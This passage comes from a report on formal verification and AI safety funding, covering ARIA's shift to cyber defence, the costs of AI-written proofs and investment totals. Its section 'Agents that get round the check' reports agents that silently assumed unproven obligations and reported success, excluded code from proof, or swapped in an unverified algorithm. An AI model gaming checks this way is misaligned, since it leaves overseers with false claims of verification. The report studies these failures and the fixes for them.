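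The programme's applications changed just as much. ARIA dropped the second round for physical systems and on 20 May 2026 opened a £20 million call for cyber defence. The call offered three to six Blue Teams about £2.5–3.5 million each to build software and prove its security properties, and a single Red Team £2–3 million to try to break that software. Work runs in eight-week cycles, with six weeks for building and proving, one for attacks and one for choosing the next target.

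One of ARIA's suggested targets is a program that manages a private network built with WireGuard, a popular tool for encrypted connections. The program decides which devices may connect to which others. Its specification would require that a device can find and reach another only if the access policy permits it, even after someone adds a device, changes a key or withdraws permission. The proof would assume that WireGuard's encryption works and that each device's identity was issued correctly.

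ARIA's case for security rests partly on an imbalance between attack and defence. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* argues that better bug-finding AI helps both sides about equally, but defenders must also install the fix, which gives attackers time to act. A proof removes a whole class of bugs before anyone finds them. However, ARIA estimates that only 30–40% of cybercrime losses occur without phishing, other deception or compromised suppliers, so proofs would still leave most losses unprevented.

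By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight security projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Its overview of the awards doesn't list the amounts. In late November the call was still open, with a review every quarter (ARIA's *Funding*). The programme's total remains £59 million.

### Were ARIA's reasons good ones?

The first reason, that general models were gaining the skills anyway, is convincing, within limits. AI companies with far larger budgets were already training models to write code and proofs, so £18 million would have bought a small head start at best. The work was therefore not underfunded in the sense that matters to a funder, because an extra pound did more good elsewhere. ARIA's tools might also speed up the companies' work. Dalrymple expects AI developers to train models on them, because a model rewarded for passing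 tests can learn to cheat the tests, while a proof checker accepts only work that is correct in every case.

But better general models do not replace everything the organisation was for. Most of the application dealt with governance and security, and ARIA wanted a place where powerful AI would serve the public under a board without a profit motive, which a commercial model that writes good proofs does not provide. However, a secure facility does less good if similar AI is on sale outside it. In its account of the change in applications, ARIA says it had originally allowed for the possibility that dangerous AI would not be openly available, and that this turned out to be wrong.

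ARIA's second reason was that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA offers less evidence for this judgement, though the logic holds. A gatekeeper slows its user down and blocks some profitable actions, so a developer who adopts one alone may lose customers to those who do not. Much of a demonstration's value lay in persuading governments to make everyone adopt gatekeepers, so it is worth less if they will not do so in time. But governments can hardly require a technology that nobody has shown to work, so giving up the demonstration makes agreement slightly less likely still.

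Time probably mattered as much as either reason. Dalrymple said that AI was changing society sooner than expected and that results come faster in information technology. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall. One can be built and attacked within months, while a grid operator would want years of trials before trusting an AI controller. Because the programme ends in 2027, ARIA faced the same choice as the funder in the toy model who had to show results within five years. Security also had a precedent in HACMS, whose former leader, Fisher, was about to become ARIA's chief executive when Dalrymple gave the interview.

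### An alliance with AI and a retreat from the physical world

ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof because it expected progress in AI to make those tools more useful. In this case, formal verification did not lose funding to a method that scales with compute.

The proof work itself now also uses a lot of compute. A Blue Team that starts in September 2026 can fit in about seven cycles by the end of November 2027. At up to £200,000 per cycle, compute could cost it £1.4 million, or 40–56% of its grant, and most of the rest pays for staff. CompCert and seL4 spent their money almost entirely on people. If spending this much of a grant on compute works, a funder can put several million pounds into a small verification team without merely raising its wages. That would remove part of the disadvantage described by the expert-supply hypothesis.

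ARIA still wants teams with a rare combination of skills in security, formal methods and AI-assisted engineering. It was prepared to keep the call open until it found suitable teams, but it funded eight projects, more than the six Blue Teams and one Red Team it had planned for. Unless ARIA lowered its standards, a lack of qualified applicants did not limit spending at this scale.

The original gatekeeper was supposed to judge what an AI does to a power grid or a supply of medicines. ARIA has given up that harder goal, at least for now. In the security projects, an AI writes a program and a proof checker accepts or rejects it. The checker is still a gatekeeper, but its world model only has to describe the programming language, the processor and what an attacker can send over a network. Dickson's main objection is much weaker there, because engineers designed nearly everything the model has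 to describe.

ARIA may return to physical systems. Its thesis still covers neural networks that control machinery, and leaves open another call for applications in 2027. But a call that late is very unlikely to produce a working grid controller before the programme ends. Evidence on whether anyone can model a physical system well enough for a gatekeeper will have to come mainly from the nine first-round teams, whose projects ARIA designed as groundwork for products it no longer plans to fund.

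## Proofs written by AI: what they now cost and what they cover

ARIA's security teams rely on AI agents to write both programs and proofs. In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that such agents would bring formal verification into the mainstream. He expected AI to make proofs far cheaper. He also expected it to increase the need for them, because he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. Several projects in 2026 measured the cost of AI-written proofs, which has dropped sharply. The cost of specifications has not fallen as much.

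### Why a fallible writer is acceptable

An agent writes a proof of a formal statement. The proof checker either accepts the proof or returns an error message showing which step failed. The agent uses the message to revise the proof and resubmits it, until the checker accepts it or the budget runs out.

Failed proofs can lead an agent to bugs. Suppose an agent has to prove that the binary-search line `mid = (low + high) / 2` stays within range for 32-bit integers. The checker reports an unproven step because nothing shows that `low + high` is at most 2,147,483,647. The agent tries other arguments, but the checker rejects them all because the claim is false. The agent then tries large values, finds the overflow and rewrites the line as `mid = low + (high - low) / 2`. The checker accepts the proof of the new line.

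Kleppmann argues that it doesn't matter if the language model "hallucinates nonsense" along the way, because the checker will reject it. Suppose only 1% of an agent's attempts at a proof are correct. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. The checker spares an expert from reading all 500 to find the five or so correct ones, so a funder can pay for more attempts, and computing power starts to replace expert labour.

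The checker also stops errors from piling up in long proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. If each of those theorems had a 99.9% chance of being right and nobody checked them, the chance that all were right would be less than one in a trillion. According to Anthropic's technical report, people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement but wrote no mathematics. Earlier, when Claude Code was new, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that the tool could complete many complex steps but needed an expert as "project manager".

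### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest verification project on ordinary software so far. Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, chose 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

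Each of these libraries comes with small test programs, called entry points, that a fuzzer uses to pass data to part of the library. Anthropic and Theorem automatically turned 239 of these tests into specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each specification requires the program to exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a failed assertion or a memory-safety error such as writing outside an array. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

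This was a clever way to deal with the shortage of specifications. The libraries' developers and testers had already chosen the entry points, and "does not crash" is a sensible requirement for almost any program.

The proofs concern machine code for RISC-V, an open processor design, and rely on a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux. Because Claude reasoned about the compiled code, nobody has to trust the compiler or rewrite the libraries in a language designed for verification. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, reports about 180 million lines in total for the proof assistant Rocq. A compiled program with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. The seL4 proof has 23 lines per line of C, and a line of C usually becomes several instructions, so Claude's proofs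 are very long for what they establish.

Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. This is good evidence that fuzzing misses many bugs, even in programs that Google has fuzzed for years. It is weaker evidence that proof is a good way to find bugs, because AI models now also find many just by reading code.

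Two smaller parts of the project covered more than crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of Python's rules. To test the description, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on this interpreter and the standard one. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining differences were known edge cases.

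### What the no-crash proofs leave out

OpenNET notes that the project did not model risks from multithreading, shared libraries loaded at startup, or hardware faults. A library may also contain functions that no entry point reaches.

Most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors, not RISC-V. Compiling the same library for x86 produces different machine code, so the proof doesn't carry over. A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented what the two companies believe is the first published proof covering a complete Linux program of this kind on x86. The project used AI models guided by human experts. Leip calls x86 notably harder to model than RISC-V.

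A program can also meet the specification and still be useless. An XML reader that returned an empty document for every file would never crash. A more realistic problem is a logic bug, in which a program runs smoothly but breaks a rule its developers never wrote down, such as by showing one user another user's files. The no-crash proofs don't rule these bugs out. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that they rarely cause the kind of failure that automatic tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best.

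### The price of a proof

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on more demanding specifications. It turned 43 pieces of real software, such as a calendar, a digital signature library and a smart contract, into Lean projects, each with a list of specifications. The agents had 90 minutes to write the code for each project and prove that it met every specification. A project with one missing proof counted as a failure.

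| Agent | Projects completed (of 43) | Total cost | Cost per completed project |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort tested | 27 | $2,865 | $106 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | $1,983 | $248 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | $633 | $317 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 | $928 | $464 |

The agent with the highest total cost had the lowest cost per completed project, because it failed less often. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so these success rates are probably out of date. The Claude models were also still writing proofs when their time ran out.

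More attempts would not have solved everything, though. The 500-attempt calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but every agent failed the same specifications in one project, a smart contract that works like a piggy bank. The agents all proved 17 specifications about single operations, for example that only the owner can smash the bank, but none proved the six about every state the contract could ever reach. Those six need invariants, the part of the work that also took the seL4 team longest.

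*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes encryption and network software that AI agents wrote in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for verification. Philipp works at secunet, a German security company. An automatic tool proved 49,280 obligations across the collection. Three of the modules together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 of AI use. One of the three was FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme meant to resist quantum computers. A junior developer had needed about six weeks to write and prove a comparable version, while Philipp needed about six hours. That is a 40-fold saving in time, or about 20-fold after counting time spent on reviews and on preparing instructions for the agents. Philipp calls this single comparison illustrative only.

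The project in Hickey (2026), *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, had the widest scope and the fewest people. Over five weeks of evenings and weekends, Hickey used consumer subscriptions to direct five AI agents as they built a compiler, a small multitasking system and a RISC-V processor. No person read any of the proofs or wrote any of the circuit description. In August 2026, Hickey submitted the design to a service that manufactures small chips for hobbyists and researchers.

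The proofs cover this chain unevenly. In the version submitted on 10 August, 288 of the processor's 902 flip-flops (cells that each store one bit) came from designs that Lean had checked. The agents wrote the circuits for the other 614 directly. Automatic solvers then checked that later stages of chip design preserved the circuits.

Hickey is also an unusually experienced user, having taught at Caltech and built a proof system before this project, and describes the result as an existence proof that may not generalise to other researchers. It shows that one expert can now do the work of a team, but not that someone without such training could.

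### Why person-years are a poor yardstick

| Project | What the proofs cover | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | A kernel's C code meets its full specification | 20 person-years |
| CompCert (2009) | Compiled programs behave as their source code prescribes | 3 person-years |
| CertiRocq, one pass (2026) | One step of a compiler preserves meaning | Guidance during 94.5 hours of development |
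| FrodoKEM (2026) | No run-time errors, such as overflows | About 6 hours of supervision |
| Hickey's chip (2026) | Parts of a chain from application to processor | One person, five weeks part-time |

The proofs differ most in the properties they establish. Proving that FrodoKEM never overflows is much easier than proving that it encrypts correctly, and the code contained an encryption error that the overflow proof did not detect.

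The recent projects also relied on a great deal of earlier work. The seL4 team spent 9 person-years on tools and libraries, while the agents of 2026 could use mature proof assistants and models trained on decades of published work. The hours in the table also exclude the work of training the supervisors and the AI models.

Lines of proof are a worse basis for comparison. At seL4's rate of about 10,000 lines per person-year, the 180 million lines for the OSS-Fuzz libraries would have taken 18,000 person-years, but no human team would have written 33 lines of proof for every machine instruction.

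The fairest comparison is probably the CertiRocq pass mentioned in connection with CompCert, because experts had already spent several months proving a closely related pass in the same proof assistant. Paraskevopoulou puts the agent's time at 94.5 hours. If "several months" means three months of full-time work, the agent was about five times faster. This still overstates the agent's advantage somewhat, because the agent used the experts' proof as a model.

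AI probably cuts the labour needed for a proof by a factor of five to forty on tasks like these, and by less or not at all where the agents get stuck.

### Agents that get round the check

A proof checker rejects invalid proofs, but an agent can sometimes change what it has to prove. In Philipp's first attempt at ML-KEM, another encryption scheme, the agent could not prove some obligations, so it instructed the tool to assume them and reported success. A human reviewer noticed the assumptions. After Philipp banned them, the agent began excluding whole pieces of code from the proof. Philipp could not ban that outright, because code that accesses the network has to be excluded.

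Ye and colleagues found a subtler trick while developing their benchmark. An agent had to write a function that finds the shortest route through a network and prove that the result is always the shortest. It defined the function as "the number that meets the specification", which made the proof trivial, and then told Lean to run a different, ordinary algorithm whenever someone used the program. The proof did not apply to that algorithm, but testing would not have revealed the trick because the algorithm gave the right answer on all 20,440 networks the researchers generated. The benchmark now rejects any code that uses the Lean feature that allows this substitution.

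Most of these problems have technical fixes. The benchmark copies only the agent's code and proofs into a fresh version of the project, so any changes the agent made to the specifications have no effect. It also lists every assumption a proof relies on. A company that buys AI-written proofs will need similar precautions, and someone who knows the proof tool well will have to design them.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

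A proof obtained without cheating can still leave out the property that matters. One of Philipp's modules implements SSH, a protocol for logging into remote computers. SSH derives each encryption key from four values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped the second and third. Every proof obligation still passed, because the obligations covered only run-time errors. The opening exchange with another computer also worked. The mistake appeared when the program could not properly decrypt its first encrypted packet from OpenSSH, the most widely used implementation of the protocol. Testing two copies of the new program against each other would not have revealed the mistake, because both would have derived the same wrong keys.

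The FrodoKEM code had a similar problem. It encoded two bits at a time, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. Official test data for the larger versions exposed the error. In both cases, the proof tool could have caught the bug if someone had thought to include the missing rule in the specification.

CompCert gives a rough estimate of how much effort AI-written proofs can save when the rest of the work stays the same. Proofs made up 76% of its lines. If effort was proportional to the number of lines, proofs that took no human effort would have cut the work from three person-years to about 0.7. If AI had also written the compiler, formally defining the languages would still have taken 0.3 person-years. Once AI has made proofs easy to produce, making them even easier saves hardly any effort, and most of the remaining work is specifying what to prove.

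Each project in Vero took between several hours and a few days of human work to choose the code, check its translation into Lean and review the specifications. At the £0.25 million a year assumed in the toy model, one expert day costs about £1,100, more than ten times the best agent's cost per completed proof. Some of the human work was specific to building a benchmark, so an ordinary project might need less.

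AI can also help with specifications. Ye and colleagues let agents prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that several contradicted each other, which exposed errors that human reviewers had missed. But a consistent specification can still describe the wrong program. Some agents also replaced a fast algorithm with a slow one that was easier to verify, which was allowed because the specifications didn't require speed.

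Hickey uses what he calls certificates to make statements easier to review. A certificate is a simpler statement that follows from the one the agent proved. If the agent has proved that a function sorts every list, a certificate might state that it turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. Because Lean checks that the certificate follows, a reader who understands only the certificate can never believe more than the agent proved. The reader may still overlook a missing requirement that is important, so Hickey also writes the objective in plain English before work begins and has an agent look for gaps in it.

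### Keeping models and proofs up to date

Someone also has to describe the processor, the operating system and the network. This is expensive, but many projects can share one description. If Leip's colleagues finish a good model of x86, for instance, it could support proofs about thousands of programs.

Proofs need maintenance with every release. A new version of a library or compiler produces different machine code, so somebody has to repair the old proof or generate a new one. This has long been a problem for solver-based methods. The solver Z3 found thousands of bugs at Microsoft, but according to Lean, minor edits to a program kept breaking proofs about the whole program. Z3's creator, Leonardo de Moura, started Lean in 2013 to combine automatic proof with proofs that people guide.

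Agents should make proofs cheaper to repair, since they can read the checker's error messages and try again overnight. There is less evidence for this than for savings on new proofs. Ye and colleagues did not test maintenance and list it as future work.

### Who was right about the economics?

In November 2026, Keles wrote in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that it was hard to deny that AI had made formal verification mainstream. Verification start-ups had multiplied, and leading developers of AI coding tools were discussing proofs in public. In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) also pointed to a large rise in web searches for formal verification. Gavran attributed the rise mainly to AI coding, partly because people no longer fully understand the programs that agents write.

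These are signs of interest, but they do not show that most software now comes with a proof. Kleppmann was right that proofs would get cheaper, but it is too early to tell whether he was right about adoption. Interest grew as soon as proofs needed less expert time, which supports the expert-supply hypothesis.

Donaldson's more cautious forecast has held up well. He expected AI to help with three problems of scale (proofs, tools and teams), and there was progress on all three in 2026. He was less sure that AI would help with algorithmic limits, but agents can get around some of them by writing proofs that a solver cannot find. Philipp's agent did this for two obligations, using the proof assistant Isabelle. The piggy bank's six unproved specifications suggest that other limits remain.

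Even enthusiasts worry about what people take a proof to mean. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a claim by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, that asking a Claude model to describe one of the company's software kits in Lean led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They accept that the bugs were real. But the AI wrote both the description and the proofs, and if it described the software wrongly, the proofs were about a different program. They conclude that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Their company sells that expertise, but the SSH and FrodoKEM errors support their conclusion.

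Keles adds that people use "formally verified" for very different things, so the label alone gives him little confidence that a system is correct. A customer may well assume that a "formally verified" library gives correct answers, even if the proofs show only that it doesn't crash.

### What has become cheaper

Proofs of mathematical theorems have gained the most. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, so a mathematician can review it quickly, and nobody has to read the 13 million lines of proof. For comparison, the computer-checked proof of the four-colour theorem, a landmark in 2005, had about 60,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*.

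AI has made proofs about ordinary code much cheaper, but specifications only slightly cheaper. Buyers therefore gain most when a specification already exists, as with a compression format, an encryption standard or an old program that a new one must match. They gain much less with a business application whose owners have never agreed on what it should do.

The software around an AI system benefits as other code does. Donaldson's project on verified software for serving language models looks likely to benefit because it starts from an unusually clean specification. Engineers can also write down the rules for containers that hold AI agents and for barriers between different customers' data. But many of these systems run several tasks at once, which makes them harder to verify than the single-threaded programs in the Anthropic and Theorem project. Vero includes almost no systems of this kind.

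Proving anything about the behaviour of a large AI model has not become noticeably easier. Agents can build better tools for analysing neural networks, as Vibecheck's success in the 2026 competition showed, and they may extend proofs to larger networks. But they still lack a specification of harmful behaviour, which cheaper proofs do not provide.

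## How much money verification for AI safety receives

Between July 2025 and November 2026, investors put at least $593 million into companies that use AI to produce machine-checked proofs. These companies prove mathematical theorems, check code or check individual answers from an AI model. None of them raised the money to prove how a trained model behaves in general. The funding closest to that goal is public money, and the known grants are small.

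Venture rounds, programme budgets and contract values measure different things, and none of them records spending. A venture round is money a company has raised and will spend over several years. A programme budget is money a funder has committed. If a contract is "worth up to" some amount, that amount is the most the contractor can receive.

### What investors paid for

| Company | Date | Raised | Purpose at the time |
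|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic | July 2025 | $100m | Mathematics |
| Axiom | October 2025 | $64m | Mathematics |
| Harmonic | November 2025 | $120m | Mathematics |
| Midas | February 2026 | $10m | Individual AI answers |
| Axiom | March 2026 | $200m | Code written by AI |
| Pramaana | June 2026 | $27m | Individual AI answers |
| &Truth | October 2026 | $70m | Code |
| Sequent | November 2026 | $2.2m | Code |

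By this classification, mathematics received $284 million (48%), code $272 million (46%) and individual AI answers $37 million (6%). The total is a minimum. For example, it leaves out Logos Research, a company from Imperial College London that wants to make AI-written code reliable enough for algorithmic trading. Silverman reports in *Logos Research plans to make AI reasoning trustworthy in high-stakes environments* that Khosla Ventures and two other investors funded the company.

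Funding for mathematics is also hard to separate from funding for code. Axiom first set out to build an "AI mathematician", according to NeuronFeed's *Axiom Math*, but SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026) describes a second funding round aimed at software. Harmonic's system Aristotle solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with formally verified proofs, according to the company's *Announcing Our Series C Funding As We Build Momentum Towards Mathematical Superintelligence*. In October 2026 Harmonic extended Aristotle to C programs and chip designs, according to EconoTimes' *Harmonic Adds Formal Checks for C Software and Verilog Hardware*. If all of Harmonic's funding were counted as funding for code, code's share would be 83%.

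Counting Harmonic's $120 million twice would inflate the total. This could happen because the company raised the money in November 2025 but did not reveal Nvidia's participation until January 2026 (SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia’s NVentures backs Harmonic AI in funding round for mathematical superintelligence* (2026)). Counting valuations as funding would also inflate the total, since a company can spend only the money it raised. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) gives Axiom's valuation in March as $1.6 billion, about five times its October valuation.

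Among the companies that began with code, &Truth has raised the most money. One of its founders, Clark Barrett of Stanford, helped create Reluplex, the early tool for verifying neural networks, and now leads a company that checks ordinary programs. &Truth estimates that AI makes verification at least 100 times faster and that its own automation adds another factor of 100. Together these would cut the 20 person-years spent verifying seL4 to about three and a half hours. Kim (2026), in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*, notes that the company published no benchmark results to support the claim. The projects of 2026 suggest savings of five to forty times, so investors are counting on much larger savings than anyone has measured.

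The company is also working on a "specification factory" to turn business requirements into formal specifications. This is probably the more valuable half of its plan, because the cost of specifications has fallen much more slowly than the cost of proofs. As of late October, the company had announced no product or customer, according to TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs*.

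Sequent is much smaller but already has a paying customer, the cryptocurrency exchange Curve. In 2023 attackers used a compiler bug to take more than $60 million from Curve and other projects. Dina (2026) reports in *London startup Sequent raises $2.2M to mathematically prove code safe* that Sequent's chief executive, Charles Cooper, had accidentally introduced the bug. Like Intel, Curve started paying for proofs after an expensive mistake, and Sequent has since proved that no user of one type of Curve pool can take more than a set limit from depositors.

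Both companies have links to AI safety. &Truth describes its backers as leaders in AI safety and venture capital but does not name them. Sequent's technical chief used to do safety research at Google DeepMind, and one of Sequent's lead investors is the firm of Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round. But both companies prove properties of ordinary code, so money from people who care about AI safety does not necessarily pay for proofs about AI.

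Pramaana and Midas come closer. SiliconANGLE's *Pramaana Labs raises $27M to make AI prove its answers* (2026) describes a product that withholds an AI model's answer unless it can prove the answer correct under the rules of a field such as tax. For example, if a model tells a freelancer that the full price of a laptop is deductible, the product looks for a proof based on the tax rules and the facts the freelancer entered. If it finds none, the freelancer gets no answer. According to Chowdhry's *Midas* (2026), Midas applies formal verification to AI outputs, data and reasoning.

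Such products are gatekeepers for answers, much as ARIA's design was a gatekeeper for actions. A proof covers only one answer and doesn't show whether the model's next answer is correct. It also requires written rules, so tax law is a reasonable candidate, but medical diagnosis, which Pramaana also wants to cover, is much harder.

These funding rounds fit the expert-supply hypothesis. Once AI could write proofs, a company could spend $100 million on computing, and investors provided the money within about a year. But Harmonic pitches "mathematical superintelligence" to its investors, so they are partly funding AI that reasons well, using proofs to train and check it.

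### Government programmes

Public money arrives in smaller amounts:

| Programme | Amount | Kind of figure | Object of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59m, 2024–2027 | Committed budget | Theory and tools, code, some physical systems |
| DARPA's PROVERS, one contractor | $6m | Contract | Code |
| DARPA's expMath, one university | Up to $5.0m, 2026–2029 | Contract ceiling | Mathematics |
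| DARPA's CLARA, each award | Up to $2m over two years, from 2026 | Ceiling on offer | AI that combines learning with logical reasoning |

At an assumed $1.30 to the pound, ARIA's budget is about $77 million, or roughly $19 million a year if ARIA spreads it evenly.

DARPA divides its support among several programmes. DARPA's *PROVERS* describes tools that guide ordinary software engineers and reduce the work of repairing proofs after a change. Defense and Munitions' *BAE Systems* reports a $6 million contract. According to DARPA's April 2025 call, expMath aims to speed up pure mathematics by having AI break problems into smaller lemmas and translate between mathematicians' language and a proof assistant's. HigherGov's *HR001126CE054* lists up to $5,046,736 over three years for the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), to support an average of eight full-time staff. This is about $210,000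 per person-year, which is useful for comparison with the other grants.

DARPA's published budget lines are too broad to give a sensible total for verification. Congress approved $293 million in fiscal year 2025 for the line that includes PROVERS and expMath, but HigherGov's *Defense Research Sciences* lists atomic clocks, new materials and wound healing under the same line, without a separate amount for each programme. The request for 2026 was zero, which seems to reflect a change of label rather than a cut, since a new line with a request of $360.5 million takes over earlier basic research (HigherGov's *Emerging Opportunities*).

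Secret programmes could make the true figure larger. DARPA's advanced technology budget includes DAT-06, a project that pays for classified work not described in public budget documents, according to HigherGov's *DARPA Advanced Technology Development*. Forecast International's *DARPA’s Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization* (2026) puts the 2026 request for DAT-06 and one other project at roughly $1.4 billion. If 1% of that paid for verification, it would add $14 million a year, about eight times the yearly value of UCLA's contract. The real share could be zero or several times larger, and the work may have nothing to do with AI. Outside researchers also cannot build on classified tools and results they never see.

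Other public funders support safety research more broadly. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation launched a $20 million programme on safe machine-learning systems with Open Philanthropy, a large American charitable funder. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund with contributions from other governments, companies and charities. Both programmes cover many methods besides verification, so neither figure can be added to a total for verification.

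These totals also exclude the AI laboratories' own work, which may be expensive. Anthropic's proofs for 123 software libraries and its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took staff time and a lot of computing, which a smaller organisation would have had to buy.

### How much reaches AI behaviour

DARPA's AIQ programme probably comes closest to proofs about what AI models do. Its researchers are testing whether mathematics, combined with better measurement, can guarantee an AI system's capabilities and predict when the system won't show them. *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* criticises ordinary evaluations because a model that answers a question correctly may get a reworded version wrong.

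But a model can be guaranteed capable without being safe. One that provably answers chemistry questions in any wording would be more useful to both students and poisoners. Some of the money also pays for testing. The contractor Kitware, for example, builds changing sets of test questions and uses adversarial methods to find difficult ones (Kitware, *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings*, 2025). The programme has many teams, so its budget could considerably change the total for verification.

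Grosof (2026) told prospective applicants in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* that CLARA supports exploratory research on systems that learn and reason with high assurance. Each award is capped at $2 million (Granted AI, 2026), which would pay for fewer than five people for two years at UCLA's cost per person. CLARA also favours new designs that are easier to reason about, and a proof about such a system would not apply to the language models that people already use.

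Three of ARIA's 22 theory projects have titles about verifying neural networks, machine learning or AI agents. Titles are a crude guide, since the mathematics in other projects could also be useful for verifying AI. But ARIA's entire budget equals only 13% of what the companies raised, and counting all of it as money for proofs about AI behaviour would be a large overestimate.

### Comparison with other safety research and with computing

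Work on proofs about AI behaviour almost certainly gets less money than other AI safety research. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, said it expected to spend roughly $40 million on technical safety research over five months. It invited proposals in 21 areas, including interpretability and ways of detecting deceptive behaviour. The $40 million is about twenty times the largest CLARA award. Including the laboratories' interpretability and evaluation teams would widen the gap.

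Verification is underfunded in the sense that it gets less money than rival methods. Some of the gap reflects what each method can currently do, since interpretability researchers and evaluators can work on the newest models, whereas the verifiers of 2026 struggled with GPT-2.

The gap between funding for verification and spending on computing is far larger. Microsoft said in January 2025 that it was on track to invest about $80 billion in AI data centres that financial year. The eight venture rounds, spread over 17 months, total 0.7% of that amount.

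This ratio shows the scale of the AI industry but is not evidence that verification is neglected. Microsoft builds data centres mainly to sell services to customers, and would not have given the money to proof researchers if it had built fewer. If it halved its budget, verification's share would double even though researchers received no more money. A fully funded field of 100 people at $400,000 each would still cost only $40 million a year, or 0.05% of Microsoft's figure. Some of the money is also counted on both sides of the comparison, since companies such as Harmonic need computing power to train their models.

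### Could the field use more?

A general shortage of capital probably no longer keeps qualified people in mathematics and code from doing useful work. Kleppmann guesses that a few hundred people can write proofs for large systems. If there are 300, employing them all at $210,000 each would cost $63 million a year, so the $593 million would last more than nine years. In practice it would cover less time, because companies will pay higher salaries than a university and spend much of the money on computing and AI researchers.

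The number of specialists in neural network verification is harder to estimate. Thirteen tools entered the 2026 competition. If five people work on each tool, that makes 65 specialists, who would cost about $14 million a year. The real number is surely higher, since this leaves out everyone who did not enter. One philanthropist could fund the field even if it were three times that size.

The best evidence of a shortage would be a list of strong proposals that funders rejected for lack of money. ARIA's cancelled competition is weak evidence of one, because ARIA was not short of money and the £18 million award stayed in verification. ARIA had offered up to five teams funding for three and a half months to develop full proposals for the award, then gave it to nobody.

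Other signs suggest that funders could have supported more good proposals. ARIA kept its computer security call open, although it may have been waiting for better ideas. Open Philanthropy said in 2025 that it could spend substantially more than $40 million if the applications were good enough. This is only weak evidence about verification, because the offer covered safety research in general and Open Philanthropy's reviewers may have preferred experiments on current models to slow work on proofs.

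The American military's statements suggest that it thinks well of formal methods. In a June 2026 call, DARPA named them its "preferred method" for producing resilient software. Slides published by SoS-VO (2026), an American network for security research, list more than 20 cases in which military procurement programmes have adopted DARPA's formal methods work. They also mention a 2025 assessment by the Pentagon's procurement office that found benefits for cost, quality and schedule. Pilot projects to collect more such evidence run until 2028. According to Richards, contractors were reluctant because this evidence was missing.

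However, the same DARPA call encourages shorter projects. This favors teams that direct AI agents, which can finish a proof in weeks, over anyone who needs several years to train people or to work out what a proof about a language model should state.

### What another $10 million would do

An extra $10 million would make little difference to a company like Axiom, which has already raised 26 times that amount from investors. The same sum could do more if spent on things that many companies need but none can easily charge for, such as a public mathematical model of x86 processors. The need for such funding may shrink, however, because &Truth plans to publish its basic libraries as open source.

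At UCLA's rate, $10 million would pay for about 48 person-years of research on AI behaviour. Ladner and Althoff's bounds for one layer of GPT-2 are still five times too loose to connect with the next layer. A few good teams could spend several years trying to connect all twelve layers, and would either succeed or learn much more about why it is so hard. Even success would do little to make the newest models safe, but a funder could learn a lot about whether proofs about language models are possible at all for a seventh of what &Truth raised in its first round.

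## What separates funded from unfunded verification, and what would change it

Investors now readily fund proofs about mathematics and code, but hardly anyone funds proofs about how AI models behave. The funded and unfunded cases so far differ in who loses from a failure, whether anyone could write a specification, and what else the money could have bought.

| Case | Who loses from a failure | Who paid | Short, stable specification? | Expert time | Cheaper rival | Outcome |
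|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten rules for speech | The research funder | DARPA | No, but a shared score | Grew with every new rule | Statistical models, once computers were fast | Rival won |
| GPUVerify | Users of graphics software | Research funders | Yes: no data races | A small team | Fuzzing | Rival won |
| CompCert | Mostly users of the compiled programs | French state, then licence fees | Yes | 6 person-years | GCC and LLVM | Small market |
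| seL4 | Owners of the devices | Australian government, DARPA | Stable but long | 20 person-years | Kernels without proofs | Group lost its funding, then recovered |
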